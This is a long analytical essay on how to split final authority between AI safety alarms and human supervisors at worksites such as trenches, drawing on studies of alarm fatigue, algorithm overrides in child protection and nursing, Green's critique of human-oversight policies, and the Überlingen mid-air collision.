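Some of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from single cases. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* describes the loss of a fishing vessel off Scotland in 2016. The crew had switched off the flood alarm because false alarms kept waking them, and three of them drowned. A case study from the National Safety Council describes a mine where fatigue cameras set off so many alarms that management brought in a second product, which predicts fatigue. Correct alarms also caused problems there, because stopping a haul truck mid-run disrupted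 the whole operation. The case study promotes the second product, so its account of the cameras deserves some caution. Figures on whether crews still respond to AI safety alerts after several months would be more useful than either case, but they are hard to find.

### Graded alerts and time limits

One reply is to make the response proportional to the evidence. For situations where nobody can check, Manzey and colleagues recommend alarms that show how likely the danger is. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot that stops if its AI monitor detects something in its working area, and slows to 70% of its normal speed if the monitor detects something only in a band of 0.3–0.6 metres around the table. Workers repeatedly set off these responses while loading and unloading materials. The monitor is a research prototype without safety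 certification.

At the trench, a lower-grade warning could mean that the supervisor inspects the wall while the crew moves to the far end, and a higher-grade warning could mean that everyone leaves the trench. This works only if the system's scores separate dangerous walls from safe ones, which a model that flags nearly everything cannot do. Someone also has to set the boundary between the grades, and a real danger that scores just below it won't trigger an evacuation.

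Hospitals have tried adjusting alarm thresholds to each patient's condition. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, 15 care providers worked with default thresholds and 15 with adjusted ones. The group with adjusted thresholds received fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them. Sorting alarms for staff may also help. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* reports that a smartwatch aid cut nurses' median response time from 8.1 minutes to 3.3 for alarms that needed action. But *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites research showing that nurses often leave the default settings in place. An employer who counts on adjusting thresholds to each trench should therefore assign someone to do it.

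A second reply is to give the supervisor a fixed time to inspect the wall and confirm that it is safe. If the time runs out, the crew leaves. A stop-wins rule requires work to stop when nobody responds, whereas in Manzey and colleagues' experiments, a container passed unchanged if nobody responded within five seconds.

The time limit for the supervisor's inspection depends on how much warning there is before a wall collapses. If walls usually move for ten minutes before they collapse and the crew needs two minutes to climb out, the supervisor has at most eight minutes, less a safety margin. With only thirty seconds' warning, the supervisor has no time to inspect. The crew stays in the trench during the inspection, when the chance of danger is about one in twelve.

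It would usually be better for the crew to climb out first and wait while the supervisor looks. There would still be about 144 false stops per 1,000 shifts, but at ten minutes each they would take 24 hours in total, compared with 72 hours at half an hour each. Where nobody can check an alarm and a miss would be far worse than a false alarm, Manzey and colleagues favour binding orders to respond to every alarm.

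### When stopping is itself dangerous

A crew can undo a stop only if the job is safe to leave unfinished. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, studied repair crews at a water company who disliked leaving a job once they had dug down to a pipe. Leaving meant either filling the hole, which another crew then had to dig out again, or keeping it open as a hazard to the public.

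A stop makes people safer only if it removes more risk than it adds. In disagreement A, the chance of danger is 1.9%, and one in ten missed dangers leads to a burial. Staying therefore carries roughly a 1 in 530 chance of a burial, and leaving has to be safer than that. Whether a stop is safer can depend on whether it involves an evacuation, an emergency brake or a suspended load. The examples below are based on reasoning, not accident statistics.

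Evacuating a trench by ladder is normally far safer than a 1 in 530 chance of burial. That could change if the way out leads into traffic or if the only ladder stands against the moving wall. A second ladder against another wall would solve the ladder problem, but an alarm that doesn't identify the moving wall could still send people towards it. In a gas leak, going outdoors may take people into the gas.

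If a system detects a drowsy driver and brakes a loaded truck hard on a slope, the load might shift or the vehicle behind might hit the truck. Slowing down and pulling over takes longer but is probably safer, unless someone is standing in the road ahead.

If a system cuts power to a crane mid-lift, the load may be left hanging over people and moving in the wind. It would usually be safer to clear the area below and have the operator land the load in a place agreed beforehand. The system can avoid the problem by refusing the lift before the load leaves the ground.

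An employer who adopts the stop-wins rule therefore has to define what "stop" means for each job, including where people go and what happens to the equipment. Either the AI system or the supervisor can then trigger that procedure, while the crane operator or driver decides how to carry it out. The rule is unsuitable where no safe stopping procedure exists, such as partway through a lift with nowhere to land the load.

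### Authority that people do not use

The stop-wins rule gives the supervisor and the AI system equal formal power, but only the supervisor has a job to lose. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) reports on ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. It found that stopping an unsafe task depended on the circumstances as well as the worker's willingness. According to Havinga and colleagues' summary, the obstacles included fear of other people's reactions, disagreement about the risk and concern about job security. A written authority to stop helped, because workers could cite it as their reason.

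An AI alarm might help in the same way, since a supervisor who already has doubts can point to the red screen. In disagreement B, however, what the screen shows weakens the supervisor's case.

Other accounts also describe reluctance to stop work or report problems. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation for stopping work. In *A qualitative investigation of Hispanic construction worker perspectives*, one worker said nobody reported problems because they feared losing their jobs. ISHN's *The stop work authority approach*, a trade article, suggests that people also hold back because they feel less responsible for acting when others are present. A supervisor might similarly leave the decision to an AI system that can stop the work, though the article doesn't discuss AI.

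Havinga and colleagues, by contrast, found that stopping a job was common at the water company. A researcher went out with six repair crews during the three-month study. More than half of the days observed included at least one stopped job, and operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs. Their reasons included needing different tools or a bigger crew, or not being able to finish before the shift ended. They returned the job to the dispatch office without having to defend the decision, and they didn't think of it as a safety matter.

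Written procedures rarely led to a stop. In all but one crew, operators said at least one checklist they had filled in that day contained items that were impossible to meet. They carried on anyway, because the next crew would have faced the same conditions. A checklist requirement stopped a job only once, when work inside a rail corridor needed a rail observer. The operator knew this without opening the checklist, and someone could arrange for the observer to come.

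The difference arises partly because Weber and colleagues asked about stopping unsafe tasks, while Havinga and colleagues counted any job that a crew considered leaving unfinished or did leave unfinished at the planned time. Even so, the water company's experience suggests that people stop more readily when they have another way to get the job done. A supervisor who can call for better shoring and give the crew other work that afternoon will probably stop work sooner than one who has only a signed policy.

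Under the stop-wins rule, missed dangers triple if the supervisor acts on only half of their doubts when the AI shows no warning. They also triple if the supervisor notices only half as much.

### Who may restart the work

The stop-wins rule doesn't settle who can restart the work, and a careless restart can undo its benefit. Suppose the workers leave the trench after an alarm, and a minute later the supervisor glances at the walls and sends everyone back. The supervisor has in effect prevailed, and missed dangers return to 2.0 per 1,000 shifts. If the supervisor has to inspect the wall properly and then overlooks only 1% of the dangers the system flagged, missed dangers fall to about 0.3 per 1,000 shifts.

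A different problem arises when the supervisor stops work and the AI system has detected no danger. If the system can restart work whenever it detects none, the supervisor's stop ends at once.

| Who may restart | After an alarm that the supervisor disputes | After the supervisor stops work despite a clear screen |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor | Work resumes when the supervisor chooses, perhaps under pressure to finish | Work resumes when the supervisor is satisfied |
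| The AI system | Work waits for the alarm to clear, and a faulty sensor can keep the trench empty | Work resumes at once |
| Both together | A faulty sensor can keep the trench empty | Work resumes when the supervisor is satisfied |
| A qualified person who inspects the trench | The crew waits for an inspection | The crew waits for an inspection, and the supervisor may have to explain a hunch |

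US crane law offers a model. *Authority to stop operation* (2025), section 1926.1418 of Title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires that crane operators have the authority to stop and refuse to handle loads whenever there is a safety concern. The refusal stands until a qualified person determines that safety has been assured. The 2011 edition has the same wording.

Under the crane rule, an operator can stop a lift because of a concern, without proof, but it can restart only after a qualified person reaches a finding. A site manager can't order a restart on seniority alone. J. J. Keller's *Summary and Explanation of the Rule, Subpart CC* (2026) notes that a recognised degree, certificate or professional standing is one way to count as qualified. The section doesn't require the qualified person to be someone other than the operator, so an employer who wants a second opinion has to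 add that condition.

Some of these rules do not specify who decides whether work can restart. OSHAcademy's *Operator and Rigger Inspection Responsibilities*, a training text on steel erection, lets the operator refuse loads "until safety has been assured" but does not identify who decides that it has. In practice, the most senior person present may well decide. The OSHA Education Center, another training provider, describes a typical arrangement in which any worker can pause a task and a supervisor or other competent person confirms the controls before work resumes. This is quicker than waiting for a specialist, but it can return the decision to the person under the most pressure to finish.

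If the crane rule were adapted to the trench, a stop by either the AI system or the supervisor would keep the crew out until a person qualified in excavation had inspected the walls and found them safe. With the invented numbers, false stops alone would require an inspection about once every seven shifts. An employer without a specialist nearby could let the supervisor restart work after a recorded inspection of the flagged wall, and call in a specialist if the alarm continues or returns. If the supervisor called the stop, the employer could require the supervisor's agreement, as well as any specialist's, before work restarts. Under either arrangement, workers would keep their legal right to stay out of a trench they believe is unsafe.

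## The case for giving the supervisor final authority

Under the stop-wins rule, an AI system can order workers out of a trench that the supervisor has just checked and considers safe. Many people would object that a system may warn and advise, but a person should always make the decision. Governments have often said the same about their own software. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents that call for human oversight. Canada, for example, required a person to make the final decision when federal agencies used high-risk AI systems.

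The case for giving the supervisor final authority rests on three claims: someone must answer for the decision, the supervisor knows things the system does not, and the supervisor will use that knowledge well. The argument needs all three, because a supervisor who answers for the crew and knows the soil conditions but follows the system anyway adds nothing to its recommendation.

The crew gets out under both supervisor authority and the stop-wins rule in disagreement B, where only the supervisor wants to stop. The two rules differ in disagreement A, where the supervisor wants to dismiss an alarm, so the case for supervisor authority needs to be strongest there.

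### Answering for a decision

If a trench wall collapses on a crew, relatives and inspectors will want someone to explain why the workers were in the trench. Nobody can question or discipline software, so it seems natural to insist that a person decide.

But a person can answer for a decision without making it case by case. An employer who fits a gate switch to a press decides once that opening the gate will cut the power, and can defend that choice later even though nobody assessed each stop. Similarly, a manager could decide that workers must leave the trench whenever the wall alarm sounds. The manager would then answer for the choice of product, the alarm threshold, the sensor positions and the decision to leave the supervisor no discretion.

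This may even assign responsibility better. Green argues that human-oversight policies shift accountability from the leaders who choose and set up a system to frontline staff who have little control over it. In one of his examples, Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

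Having managers answer only for the general rule, and not for each decision, raises two problems. A manager at head office can explain why crews must leave a trench when an alarm sounds, but not why a particular crew climbed out into moving traffic. People may also take more care over a case if they have to account for it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. A supervisor who expects to explain a decision may inspect the trench wall more carefully. However, an employer can ask supervisors to account for what they checked whether or not they have the final say.

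Accountability is a reason to name a person who can choose, change and suspend the rule for responding to alarms, but it doesn't require anyone to decide how to respond to each one.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of knowledge that a model lacks. In his example, a formula accurately predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula, because the injury is decisive and too unusual for the formula to account for.

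A supervisor at a trench may know a specific fact that changes what the system's output means. In disagreement A, the supervisor may have seen an excavator bucket knock the post that holds a sensor, a second before the tablet reported 12 millimetres of movement. In disagreement B, the supervisor may have heard that a water main has burst uphill, and none of the sensors measures water.

Many reasons for doubting an alarm are weaker than this. Soil that looks firm does not explain a reading of 12 millimetres. The complaint that "this thing is always going off" is true of a system whose alarms are right one time in twelve, but it applies equally to every alarm, so it can't show that a particular alarm is false.

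Hospitals provide some evidence that people on the spot notice things that would otherwise be missing from a model's data. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, a warning system that draws on nurses' concern about their patients. Nurses often recognise subtle signs of decline, such as a change in pallor. In a trial, CONCERN shortened the average hospital stay by more than half a day and lowered the risk of sepsis by 7.5%.

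That result supports the claim about knowledge but not necessarily the claim about authority, because the nurses' knowledge reached the decision through the system. A supervisor could similarly tap "water in trench" on the tablet to raise the risk score. This works only for facts that the designers thought to include, and the tablet may have no option for a bucket hitting a sensor post.

In other settings, people's extra knowledge seems to add little. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked triage nurses at six hospitals to predict which emergency patients would be admitted, and compared their predictions with a model's. Across 46,912 visits, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%, according to a summary in epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025).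 Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's brought no improvement. Whatever the nurses learned from seeing the patients was either already in the model's data or not much help in predicting admission.

An employer could try to limit overrides to cases where the supervisor knows something the system doesn't, by letting supervisors dismiss an alarm only if they can name a fact that explains it. In the invented trench example, the supervisor doubts about 94 false alarms and 1.8 true ones per 1,000 shifts. Dismissing them all would avoid about 52 false stops for each extra missed danger. If the supervisor could name such a fact for 30 false alarms and, mistakenly, for 0.1 true ones per 1,000 shifts, dismissing only those would avoid 300 false stops for each extra missed danger.

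Suppose the supervisor applies a looser standard and explains away 60 false alarms and 1 true one. The overall ratio falls to 60 false stops avoided for each missed danger, and the added overrides on their own avoid only about 33. The broken-leg argument is therefore strongest when supervisors use it rarely, and a supervisor under pressure to finish has a reason to use it too often.

### Earlier evidence on overruling algorithms

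The best natural test of whether people notice a wrong output comes from child protection. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reported families. The workers decided whether to send an investigator. A software fault fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real records, so some scores were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

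The workers were more likely to depart from a score when it was wrong. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. After the visits, investigators accepted more than half of the underrated families for services, compared with 15% of the rest, which suggests that the workers had made good decisions.

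Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They clearly spotted them only at the top of the scale, where the county required a supervisor's approval not to investigate a family. Workers investigated 66% of all the families flagged by these top scores, and 57% of those the correct score would not have flagged.

A family whose risk was scored too low resembles disagreement B, and one whose risk was scored too high resembles disagreement A. If the same pattern held at a trench, supervisors would be better at catching a danger the system had missed than at recognising a false alarm. The zeros also resemble the readings of a failed sensor that reports no movement. The comparison is limited because most of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong and the "correct" score was itself a prediction.

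De-Arteaga and colleagues point to two likely reasons for the workers' success. The workers could still hear the call and open the original records, and they had learned the job before the score existed. It is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. The equivalent at a trench is a supervisor who can see the walls and the individual sensor readings, and who has worked in trenches without a tablet.

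Other field evidence is less encouraging. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who more often overruled a hiring test made worse hires on average. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that most bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it, while a minority did better. Grimon and Mills (2025) cite the bail study in *Better Together?* as evidence both that people make questionable overrides and that experts can correct some of an algorithm's biases. If people differ this much, an employer can learn little about its own supervisors from an average over all of them.

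Green adds cases from policing and the courts. London police judged three times as many of a facial-recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. Judges in several parts of the US often overruled recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. The police trusted a poor system too much, while the judges' overrides were harmful, so urging people to rely on algorithms more, or less, would not have fixed both problems.

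*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results bear directly on human final authority. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23).

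People and AI together did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

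The supervisor in the invented example makes about half as many errors as the system but misses twice as many dangers. An employer who gives the supervisor the final decision for being more accurate overall might therefore miss more dangers.

### When the prediction is wrong

More recent work has examined how much a wrong AI output worsens the judgment of people who would otherwise have judged well. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes one of the larger experiments, in which Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten historical intensive-care cases each.

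The participants worked under four conditions: no AI help, an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and both the prediction and the annotations. They could always see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), they rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for the emergencies and low concern for the other patients.

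Participants did 53–67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants could tell emergencies from non-emergencies unaided. A 100% loss would mean that they could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger loss would mean that they worried more about the non-emergencies than the emergencies.

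The AI performed poorly on some cases that nurses without AI handled easily. Its misleading predictions on those cases led nurses to misclassify the patients instead of correcting the AI. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to a prediction changed little, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. According to Ohio State University, the prediction appeared as a solid red bar that overwhelmed everything else on the screen.

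Every participant in this experiment had the final say and could ignore the red bar. They did not reliably recognise when the AI was wrong, and the researchers do not attribute the result to lack of effort or a conscious choice to let the AI decide. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes over-reliance as typically unintentional. Formal authority therefore does little to protect a supervisor's judgement if the AI's output has already changed it.

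The trench case differs from the study in ways that make it less worrying. Most participants were undergraduates reading old cases, and none could examine the patient, whereas a supervisor can climb down and check the shoring. The percentages also describe an AI at its best and worst, and do not measure how often either would occur on an ordinary site.

How the AI influences supervisors matters, as well as how strongly. If a supervisor with final authority always copies the tablet, the result is the same as under the "the AI prevails" rule. A supervisor who wants to finish the job might instead trust the system when it shows no alarm but still question its alarms, which would be worse. The crew would then leave only if the system raised an alarm and the supervisor agreed. That is the "both must agree" rule, which misses the most dangers of the four fixed rules.

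*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) reports a similar weakness in a different setting. More than 420 members of the public answered questions that tested knowledge, long-document reading and the detection of deception, among other skills. On questions where the AI was unsure, some participants saw its two most likely answers. This raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but brought no significant gain where it was wrong.

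The same study suggests how much human corrections could improve accuracy. The AI answered 68.9% of the main set of questions correctly. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions, so siding with the people in exactly those cases would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The researchers' best method, which chose between the two answers based on each side's confidence, reached 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to confirm. The participants were lay people answering text questions, and experts might have corrected more of the AI's errors.

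### A trial in which discretion helped

Grimon and Mills provide the strongest recent evidence in favour of the supervisor. In a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, child-protection teams in a US county could consult a risk score for only some of the families reported to them. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home. The teams did not have to consult it, and they still decided which families to investigate.

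Children whose scores were available to the teams had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury. The teams investigated different families, but not more of them overall. Investigations of high-scoring children did not increase, so the teams were not simply following the score. Notes from their discussions suggest that the tool drew attention to information outside the score, such as whether a family's circumstances had changed since earlier reports.

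Legal and practical constraints ruled out letting the algorithm decide alone for one group, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed. They found that people with the tool probably did better than the algorithm would have, and better than they would have if required to investigate high-scoring children. This comparison is less certain than the fall in injuries, which they measured using random assignment.

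This trial's result is compatible with the nurses' collapse in performance because the two studies measured different things. The trial's result is an average over all cases, while Morey and colleagues separated the AI's best cases from its worst. A tool can help on average and still mislead people badly on a particular case. An employer who wants fewer injuries across fifty sites may care mainly about the average, but a crew beside an unstable wall would care whether the AI is wrong about that wall.

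The child-protection workers also decided under different conditions from a supervisor at a trench. They knew what went into the score because they could open the past records the model used, and they had the caller's new allegation as separate evidence. They worked in teams of about five, while a trench supervisor usually decides alone, often with an excavator running and someone asking a question.

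One of the trial's lessons probably does transfer. A risk score estimates how bad things are, not which action would help most. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers looked for children who would benefit from another investigation, and that these were not always the children at highest risk. At the trench, the system may correctly detect that a wall is moving, while the supervisor knows whether to prop it, pump out the water or send people out by the far ladder. That is a good argument for letting the supervisor choose how to respond to an alarm, but a weaker one for letting the supervisor ignore the alarm.

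### Green's objection

Green reviews evidence that people mostly can't do the job that human oversight policies give them. He argues that the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can praise an algorithm for outperforming people, then answer complaints about its errors by pointing to the person who checks it.

Green also finds the reasoning circular. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, and upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that never changes a decision, and that if it does change decisions, the court can't offer the reassurance that the sentence would have been the same without it.

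Suppose a vendor sells worksites a camera that flags most safe scenes as dangerous, and describes it as decision support, with the supervisor always in charge. The supervisor then has to filter out the false alarms. Giving the supervisor final authority does not improve the camera, and makes it easier for worksites to keep buying it. Green's advice in such a case is to improve the algorithm or stop using it.

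He wrote about governments but notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere. He doesn't recommend handing decisions to algorithms in general. Under his framework, whether to do so depends on how much the decision relies on human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in rigorous tests. The site examples below are invented.

| The decision | Little-tested system | Well-tested system |
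|---|---|---|
| Needs little discretion, such as whether a wall has moved 10 millimetres | Mainly or only a person decides, with the system used where research shows a benefit | Mainly or only the system decides |
| Needs much discretion, such as how to make a half-shored trench safe before dark | Only a person decides | Mainly or only a person decides, with the system used where research shows a benefit |

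The most direct reply is that people sometimes do provide useful oversight. Green acknowledges the Allegheny result but also cites evidence that algorithmic errors make experts' judgements worse. The trial by Grimon and Mills is harder to discount because it came later and measured injuries to children. But it also fits Green's proposal that organisations should show that a form of oversight works before they rely on it, and most employers have no such evidence for their supervisors.

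De-Arteaga and colleagues give a different reason to keep people able to disagree with the system. Software faults are always possible, and the county would have made worse decisions if workers had been bound by the wrong scores. Testing a system beforehand might not reveal a fault that appears only in use. This argument seems right, and it supports letting a person depart from the output even when that person is on average the weaker judge. It most clearly supports the power to stop work when a dead sensor shows no danger. When the system raises an alarm, the argument supports letting someone inspect the wall and restart the job.

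Neither reply resolves Green's concern about legitimacy. He argues that even effective oversight can make a system that nobody should have bought seem legitimate. An employer can reduce that risk by judging the product on its own error rates and counting the supervisor's corrections as evidence against it.

### When final authority improves decisions

In disagreement B, the case for the supervisor is fairly strong. A person at the trench can see things that the sensors don't measure, and the Allegheny workers did best when a score was too low. The case depends mainly on the supervisor continuing to look at the trench after the screen shows no danger.

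Supervisor authority is harder to justify in Disagreement A. Suppose the employer considers one missed danger as bad as *K* false stops, and the supervisor dismisses a share *f* of false alarms and a share *t* of true ones. The system in the example raises 99 false alarms and 9 true ones per 1,000 shifts, so compared with always clearing the trench, supervisor authority avoids 99*f* false stops and adds 9*t* missed dangers. It improves decisions if 99*f* is greater than 9*tK*, or equivalently if *f*/*t* is greater than *K*/11.

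If *K* is 520, supervisors have to dismiss false alarms at about 47 times the rate of true ones. A supervisor who dismisses 95% of false alarms can therefore dismiss no more than 2% of true ones. The supervisor in the original example dismisses 20% of true alarms, far above that limit. A supervisor who inspects the flagged wall first and overlooks only 1% of real dangers stays within it.

An employer would struggle to check this from its own records. Even if its supervisors never dismissed a true alarm, it would need about 150 true alarms to be 95% confident that the dismissal rate was below 2%, and at 9 per 1,000 shifts that would take more than 16,000 shifts. It would be quicker to stage a test, showing supervisors a range of walls with correct, doubtful and plainly wrong AI outputs to see how they respond to each. Morey and colleagues recommend testing people and AI together in this way,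 and warn in AI Frontiers that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. So an employer can't assume that its longest-serving supervisors would pass.

Supervisors are more likely to judge a trench alarm correctly if they can inspect the trench wall directly, know what the sensors measure and have time to look while the crew waits outside the trench. A supervisor who oversees three trenches from a site office, relying on the same data as the system, has almost none of these advantages. Final authority over alarms would then probably make the crew less safe, because the supervisor has no better evidence than the system and has a motive to keep work going.

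A pass can also go out of date if people make less effort as an AI improves, as Athey and colleagues' model predicts. A supervisor who inspected every flagged wall in the first month may only glance at them a year later, particularly if an update has made the alarms more accurate. Employers who let supervisors dismiss alarms would need to repeat the test after such changes.

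## When an automatic system is given final authority

If supervisors can't reliably tell a true alarm from a false one, an employer could bar them from overriding the system while the alarm is sounding. The best-documented examples come from aviation and coal mining. These systems follow fixed logic and don't learn from data, so they are evidence about giving a machine final authority but not about AI.

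### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructed the final minutes from flight recorders, radar data and radio messages in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and recalculates every second the time until each reaches its closest point. At cruising altitude, it issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before that point, which alerts the crew to look for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, which despite its name is an order to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so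 that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet on crossing courses, and one controller in Zurich was responsible for them. He was also guiding a delayed arrival from a second workstation while his colleague rested, and maintenance work had removed the visual conflict warning from his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone him eleven times but could not get through.

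| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic". The aircraft are about 10 nautical miles apart |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly. The instructor in command orders the descent before the message ends |
| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev, which is just starting down, and "descend" in the Boeing, whose pilot complies within seconds |
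| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the order to climb. The instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction and places the other aircraft to the right, although it is on the left |
| 22 | TCAS issues "increase descent" in the Boeing |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't notice |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev, and the copilot points this out too |
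| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either source would probably have kept them apart if both crews had followed it. The controller had given the Boeing no new instruction, so if its crew had ignored TCAS, it would have stayed at about 36,000 feet, some 1,100 feet above the descending Tupolev. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended.

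TCAS can reverse its orders when a crew does the opposite of what it was told, but only if the aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Here they were descending at almost the same height, so no reversal came. The controller couldn't correct the mistake either, because no automatic link showed him the TCAS orders.

A worksite has the same problem when several people have to move at once. If an excavator driver obeys a siren and reverses while the supervisor waves the crew out behind the machine, the driver could hit them even though both responses were sensible. The rule on whether to follow the system or the supervisor therefore has to bind everyone involved in the movement, including subcontractors.

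### Rules that supported both crews

The BFU found that the rules of 2002 were incomplete and partly contradictory. In its operating procedures, ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, described TCAS as an aid to pilots and preserved their "best judgement and full authority" over how to resolve a conflict. ICAO clearly warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS order, but it did so in an annex of mainly technical specifications.

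The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control but required pilots to follow its instructions. The Tupolev's manual ranked controllers' instructions highest in one passage and banned manoeuvres contrary to TCAS instructions in another. European guidance stated plainly that pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller, but this was not legally binding on either operator.

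The two crews had also trained differently. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator. The Tupolev's crew had passed a theory course and practised in an aircraft on the ground, but had no simulator training with the system.

The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew kept descending against the TCAS order. It also blamed the contradictory rules and the Zurich centre's tolerance of single-controller night shifts.

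The investigators argued for putting TCAS first partly because of timing. TCAS issues an order only after the controller has failed to keep the aircraft apart, and checking with the controller would use up the time left to escape. TCAS also works only if crews everywhere comply. Finally, the investigators argued that a pilot has no better basis for the decision than the system does, because nobody could judge the other aircraft's height by eye at night and at that distance. This removes the main argument for a supervisor's discretion, which is that supervisors have local knowledge the system lacks, but only for this particular decision.

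### The rule since Überlingen

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS even against a controller's instruction. ICAO revised its rule to do so. A current version, *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, published by the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, requires pilots to follow a TCAS order immediately, even if it conflicts with an instruction from air traffic control, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

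Under the rule, once a pilot reports an order from the system, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict. During that time the controller is also not responsible for separating the aircraft from others that its manoeuvre affects, and so does not have to answer for a manoeuvre that he or she may not alter.

Pilots must follow a TCAS order unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft. ICAO adds that automatic warnings of a stall, windshear or nearby ground take precedence over TCAS.

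This exception applies when obeying the order would be dangerous, not when the pilot merely doubts that the order is right. In 2002, German guidance let pilots disregard an order if they could see the other aircraft and judged that they didn't need to change course. The newer ICAO text warns that pilots may be looking at a different aircraft from the one that triggered the order, and that they can misjudge what they see, particularly at night. A supervisor who says "the wall looks fine to me" relies on similar evidence.

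### How often pilots comply

Pilots often fail to fly TCAS orders correctly. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data from nine million flight hours to classify 38% of orders as followed and 58% as not followed or flown in the opposite direction. Compliance was markedly better twelve seconds after the order, but pilots still failed to fly almost a third of orders correctly.

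*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used recordings from the core of European airspace. According to the trade publication FlightGlobal, compliance with "climb" and "descend" orders never exceeded 30%, and about half of pilots didn't reach the required rate of climb or descent, even with a generous margin. Opposite reactions reached 22%. IFATCA, the international air traffic controllers' federation, gives 34% for opposite manoeuvres, apparently across all types of order.

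These figures measure how pilots flew, not how many collisions nearly happened. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation that ran the study, acknowledged that it was not well placed to determine whether incorrect responses had made flying less safe. It also did not examine why pilots failed to comply, according to a summary, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*. Some may have been slow, and others may have thought the order unnecessary. An average of 50 aircraft a day also flew with the orders switched off for longer than the rules allow.

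Automatic systems and human controllers still sometimes give pilots conflicting orders. The journalist David Learmount describes a Boeing 767 pilot who disregarded the system's order to descend and climbed on a controller's instruction, while the crew of a converging Airbus A319 obeyed the system's order to climb. The aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

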